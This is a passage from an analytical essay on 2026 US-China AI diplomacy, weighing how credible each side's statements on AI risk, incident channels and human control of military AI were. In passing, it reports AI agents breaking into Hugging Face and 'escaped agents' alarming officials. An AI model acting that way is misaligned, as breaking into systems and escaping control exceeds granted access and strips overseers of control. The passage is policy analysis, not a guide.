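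China's statements about its own position were hard to interpret too. Remler said that Mythos impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair", and that some leaders of Chinese laboratories had said they might never catch up. A competitor's admission that it is behind is normally believable, but the Americans should discount this one if Beijing gains from looking weak. The newspaper points to earlier negotiations, over China's entry to the World Trade Organization and over cybersecurity, in which Beijing pleaded that it lagged and won terms that Washington later regretted. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, described American worries that China's stated focus on practical applications might be "a fake out" for a hidden AGI programme, although most insiders think the focus is genuine.

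By 2026 Beijing also had a new reason to call the danger grave. It could argue that American companies were racing towards AGI and Chinese ones were not, so any duty to stop fell on the Americans. In 2024, expressing alarm could have led to limits on China itself, but by 2026 China could hope for limits on its competitor. Chinese warnings about loss of control might therefore deserve less trust in 2026 than the same warnings would have in Geneva in 2024.

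The Americans also gave Beijing reason to be guarded. Jeannette Chu, the former export control attaché who valued the talks for showing where China is going, added that cutting them off would mean losing the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. A Chinese official who read that would have good reason not to give details about failed safeguards.

### September 2026, before Xi's visit to Washington

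Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at CSIS, said the two sides were supposed to hold at least one dialogue meeting between the May summit and Xi's state visit in late September. A week before the visit, he thought a meeting was "entirely unlikely". Meanwhile, each government sent several public messages that were hard to reconcile.

China's spy chief published an article warning that runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's control. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington*, one American official said the article accurately reflected private thinking inside Xi's government. The official's remark is the closest thing to direct evidence that an American believed a Chinese statement about losing control of AI.

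There is some reason to believe the article. The spy chief described a danger to his own rulers, and Chinese officials and companies could read it as well as Americans. If he was exaggerating to influence Washington, he risked alarming people at home and prompting restrictions on Chinese companies that the state wants to succeed. Farrell and Gibbons describe how a second audience can discipline what a speaker tells the first.

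However, the American official's remark is weaker evidence than it looks. To say that an article matches private thinking, the official must already have had another source on that thinking, probably intelligence, so the article only confirmed what the official already believed. The official was also anonymous, and Trump's team was divided over whether to negotiate with China at all, so someone who favoured talks had a reason to vouch for Beijing's sincerity.

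Remler objects on different grounds. He accepts that the party would not welcome an uncontrollable AI, but calls it "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing sees a problem requiring international negotiation, especially while it believes it is behind. In the models' terms, a listener can correctly judge how grave the sender thinks the danger is and still misjudge the sender's bias. China could fear losing control of AI and respond only by tightening control at home.

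In the same period the Chinese Foreign Ministry accused Washington of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". It was responding to an American debate about AI safety set off by a researcher's public warning. The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* connects the accusation to calls from American technology leaders to pace AI development. The ministry and the spy chief may not have disagreed, since a government that fears AI can still object to a common pace that would preserve its rival's lead. But an American who heard only the ministry would have concluded that China denied the danger.

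American warnings often came with an insistence that the United States stay ahead. Sarah Heck, head of public policy at Anthropic, said at a forum that week that the United States must keep its lead because "You cannot do safety from second place." A Chinese official who already suspected a trap would take this as confirmation.

American messages were as mixed as Chinese ones. Trump called growing concern about AI a "hoax" and wrote that only China was happy about opposition to AI and data centres. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won the race, but also said the United States was open to discussing shared risks. Trump was mostly addressing American voters, and Bessent was about to negotiate with Beijing. Chinese listeners had to guess whose statements reflected American policy.

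At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump hails 'great friendship'* (2026). His foreign minister, Wang Yi, repeated the phrase in October, and Xi used it again in November. The phrase can hardly change a listener's mind, because almost any government would use it. If a worried government always says it, an unworried one says it nine times in ten, and the listener is initially 50 per cent confident that the speaker is worried, hearing it raises that confidence to 53 per cent. Repetition adds almost nothing, because the same government with the same motives is speaking each time.

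### An incident channel and a dialogue with two names

On 20 September, four days before Xi arrived, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Bessent presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said export controls were not on the agenda for AI. Stanciuc notes that these controls are the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen.

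The Americans had thus tried to prevent a repeat of Geneva by separating the issues in advance. Lai and colleagues' experiments suggest that this can help, since speakers were far more honest when the rules confined each to one issue. But it also removed a way of learning how much Beijing cares about accidents. If China could have asked for looser controls but had asked for an incident channel first, it would have shown that it valued the channel more. With the controls off the agenda, it could agree to the channel without giving up anything.

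The two governments then described their agreement differently. The American version comes from a White House fact sheet, which Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, summarises. The Chinese version comes from three statements: the official account of the New York talks in Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Commerce Ministry briefing in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and a Foreign Ministry briefing in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). (Xinhua is China's state news agency, and Global Times is a newspaper under the Communist Party.)

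| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "Inter-governmental dialogue on AI" |
| Place among other talks | A new dialogue on the risks and benefits of the technology | First held within the economic and trade consultations; the UN should be the main channel for global rules |
| Warnings of incidents | A channel between the two governments | No mention |

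The Chinese side placed the AI talks inside the trade consultations, which again put them alongside tariffs and trade disputes. Greer could keep export controls off the AI agenda, but He Lifeng's team was negotiating AI and trade in the same building, and might give a friendly answer on AI to gain something on another issue.

The White House said that the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Three days later, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, was still calling it AI, and Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) referred to the "China-US AI Dialogue". One government's report of an agreement does not show that the other government accepts it, even on a minor point that would be easy to confirm.

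The incident channel was also not ready for use. Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital. As late as 17 November, public statements didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

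Domestic reporting rules matter because cheap-talk models assume that the sender knows the facts. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told the company. Without such rules, Washington might have had nothing to report to Beijing even if it had wanted to be honest. If Beijing had then treated the silence as deception, it would have been punishing Washington for not knowing.

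### Shenzhen and the exchange due by November

The White House had promised that the dialogue would meet by November. VOA reported that experts expected the meeting around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were to meet again. On 10 November Bessent gave a speech on what the dialogue meeting should achieve, which Reuters covered in *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned against illusions, because the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

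Trump and Xi met on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and for AI to remain always under human control. The account includes several remarks by Trump, none of them about AI. The United States had not published an account when Bloomberg reported on the meeting in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Neither the Chinese account nor Bessent's interview the next day mentions a separate session of the dialogue or any exchange of testing methods. It is therefore unclear whether the promised exchange took place, or whether the two governments believe the leaders' conversation fulfilled the promise.

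Bessent did announce one result in a television interview on 20 November. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that the technology makes, according to Reuters' report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi's published words about human control are compatible with the agreement but much vaguer.

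Bessent also gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A commander who ordered an attack and then let a swarm of drones choose its own targets would break only the first version. The difference matters because both armed forces have reasons to automate. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. In September the American Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

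Bessent insisted that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". That fairly describes the Peru statement, but it fits conventional war less well, because a side that keeps people in the loop may lose to a faster one. Each government would like the other to keep the rule but might secretly break it, so the agreement reported from Shenzhen deserves less confidence than the one from Peru.

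Trump's own remarks in Shenzhen about regulating AI were mixed. Frudd, writing for the Epoch Times, quotes him as saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". But Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports his warning that regulation could hamper innovation, and VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". He may have meant that he would accept light national rules but no international ones. Beijing would need to know which of these remarks guided policy to learn anything from them.

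Competition over AI did not ease. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, closing off a way for Chinese companies to rent computing power abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026), and the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. After the meeting, Bessent used a danger that both countries face as a reason to race, arguing that Chinese models were dangerous and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier.

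### Why Beijing's tone may have changed

In 2024 Chinese officials called runaway AI an academic concern, and in 2026 China's president spoke about human control of AI at successive summits. A listener learns more from a change of message than from repetition, but this change has at least three possible explanations.

Events may have changed Beijing's mind. Chan says China is growing more concerned about loss of control and is closely watching American incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in. He adds that Xi named loss of control as a risk in a prominent speech in July, and that it appears more often in official speeches and documents. Since many of those documents instruct Chinese officials, they are better evidence of Beijing's views than remarks to American visitors.

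China's position in the race may also have changed its incentives. Chan himself observes that China seems more willing to discuss an agreement as it falls behind. A country that expects to lose gains more from a slowdown, whatever it thinks of the danger, and it would describe the danger the same way a truly frightened country would.

Trade politics could explain the friendlier tone without any change in beliefs about AI. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, described Trump as Xi's "best option" for stopping a spiral of export controls. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, pointed out that a new Congress would sit in January and that Democrats wanted stricter limits on chips. With a trade truce up for renewal on 10 January, Xi had reason to please Trump with gestures that required little of him, such as a sentence about AI safety.

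These explanations make different predictions. If Beijing is afraid, it should restrain its own developers even when Washington offers nothing in return. If it mainly wants to slow the Americans down, it should ask for restraint that falls more heavily on them. If it is courting Trump, its interest should fade once he can no longer help with chips. So far the evidence is mixed. The Los Angeles Times reports that China already has a process governing the release of its most advanced systems, and Beijing joined the September talks even though export controls were excluded. Both fit genuine concern. But Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) quotes Wang Yi as saying in October that the two countries should "not only guard against risks but also engage in cooperation", which suggests that Beijing wants more than safety from the talks.

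American behaviour also has other possible explanations. Over the summer, the Trump administration began to support a loose federal framework for releasing advanced models, after Mythos and a series of escaped agents alarmed some of its officials. Nothing suggests that Chinese warnings contributed. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that even the Republicans' setbacks in the November midterm elections had not changed Trump's basic approach to China.

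### Officials who doubt that any agreement could be verified

Top officials in the Trump administration doubt that any AI agreement with China could be credibly enforced or verified, according to the Los Angeles Times. Connor Leahy, the American director of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on extinction risk from AI, disagrees. He wants Washington to press for an international regime in which the two countries monitor each other to ensure that neither builds AI systems that improve themselves.

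The doubt weakens a promise to pause training the most, notices of escaped agents less, and the Peru statement hardly at all. It is harder to say how much it weakens a promise to keep humans involved in conventional military decisions, because that promise's value depends on what happens inside command posts that foreign inspectors are unlikely to enter.

These doubts may explain why the two governments have agreed on so little, and why their agreements require little of them. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that the relationship can bear, but he still thinks the dialogue can help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence in each other. Before that summit, Kennedy said that an outcome with few guardrails would probably suit both Trump and Xi "just fine". If he is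 right, the two presidents' reluctance to commit to much was a bigger obstacle in 2026 than their inability to believe each other.
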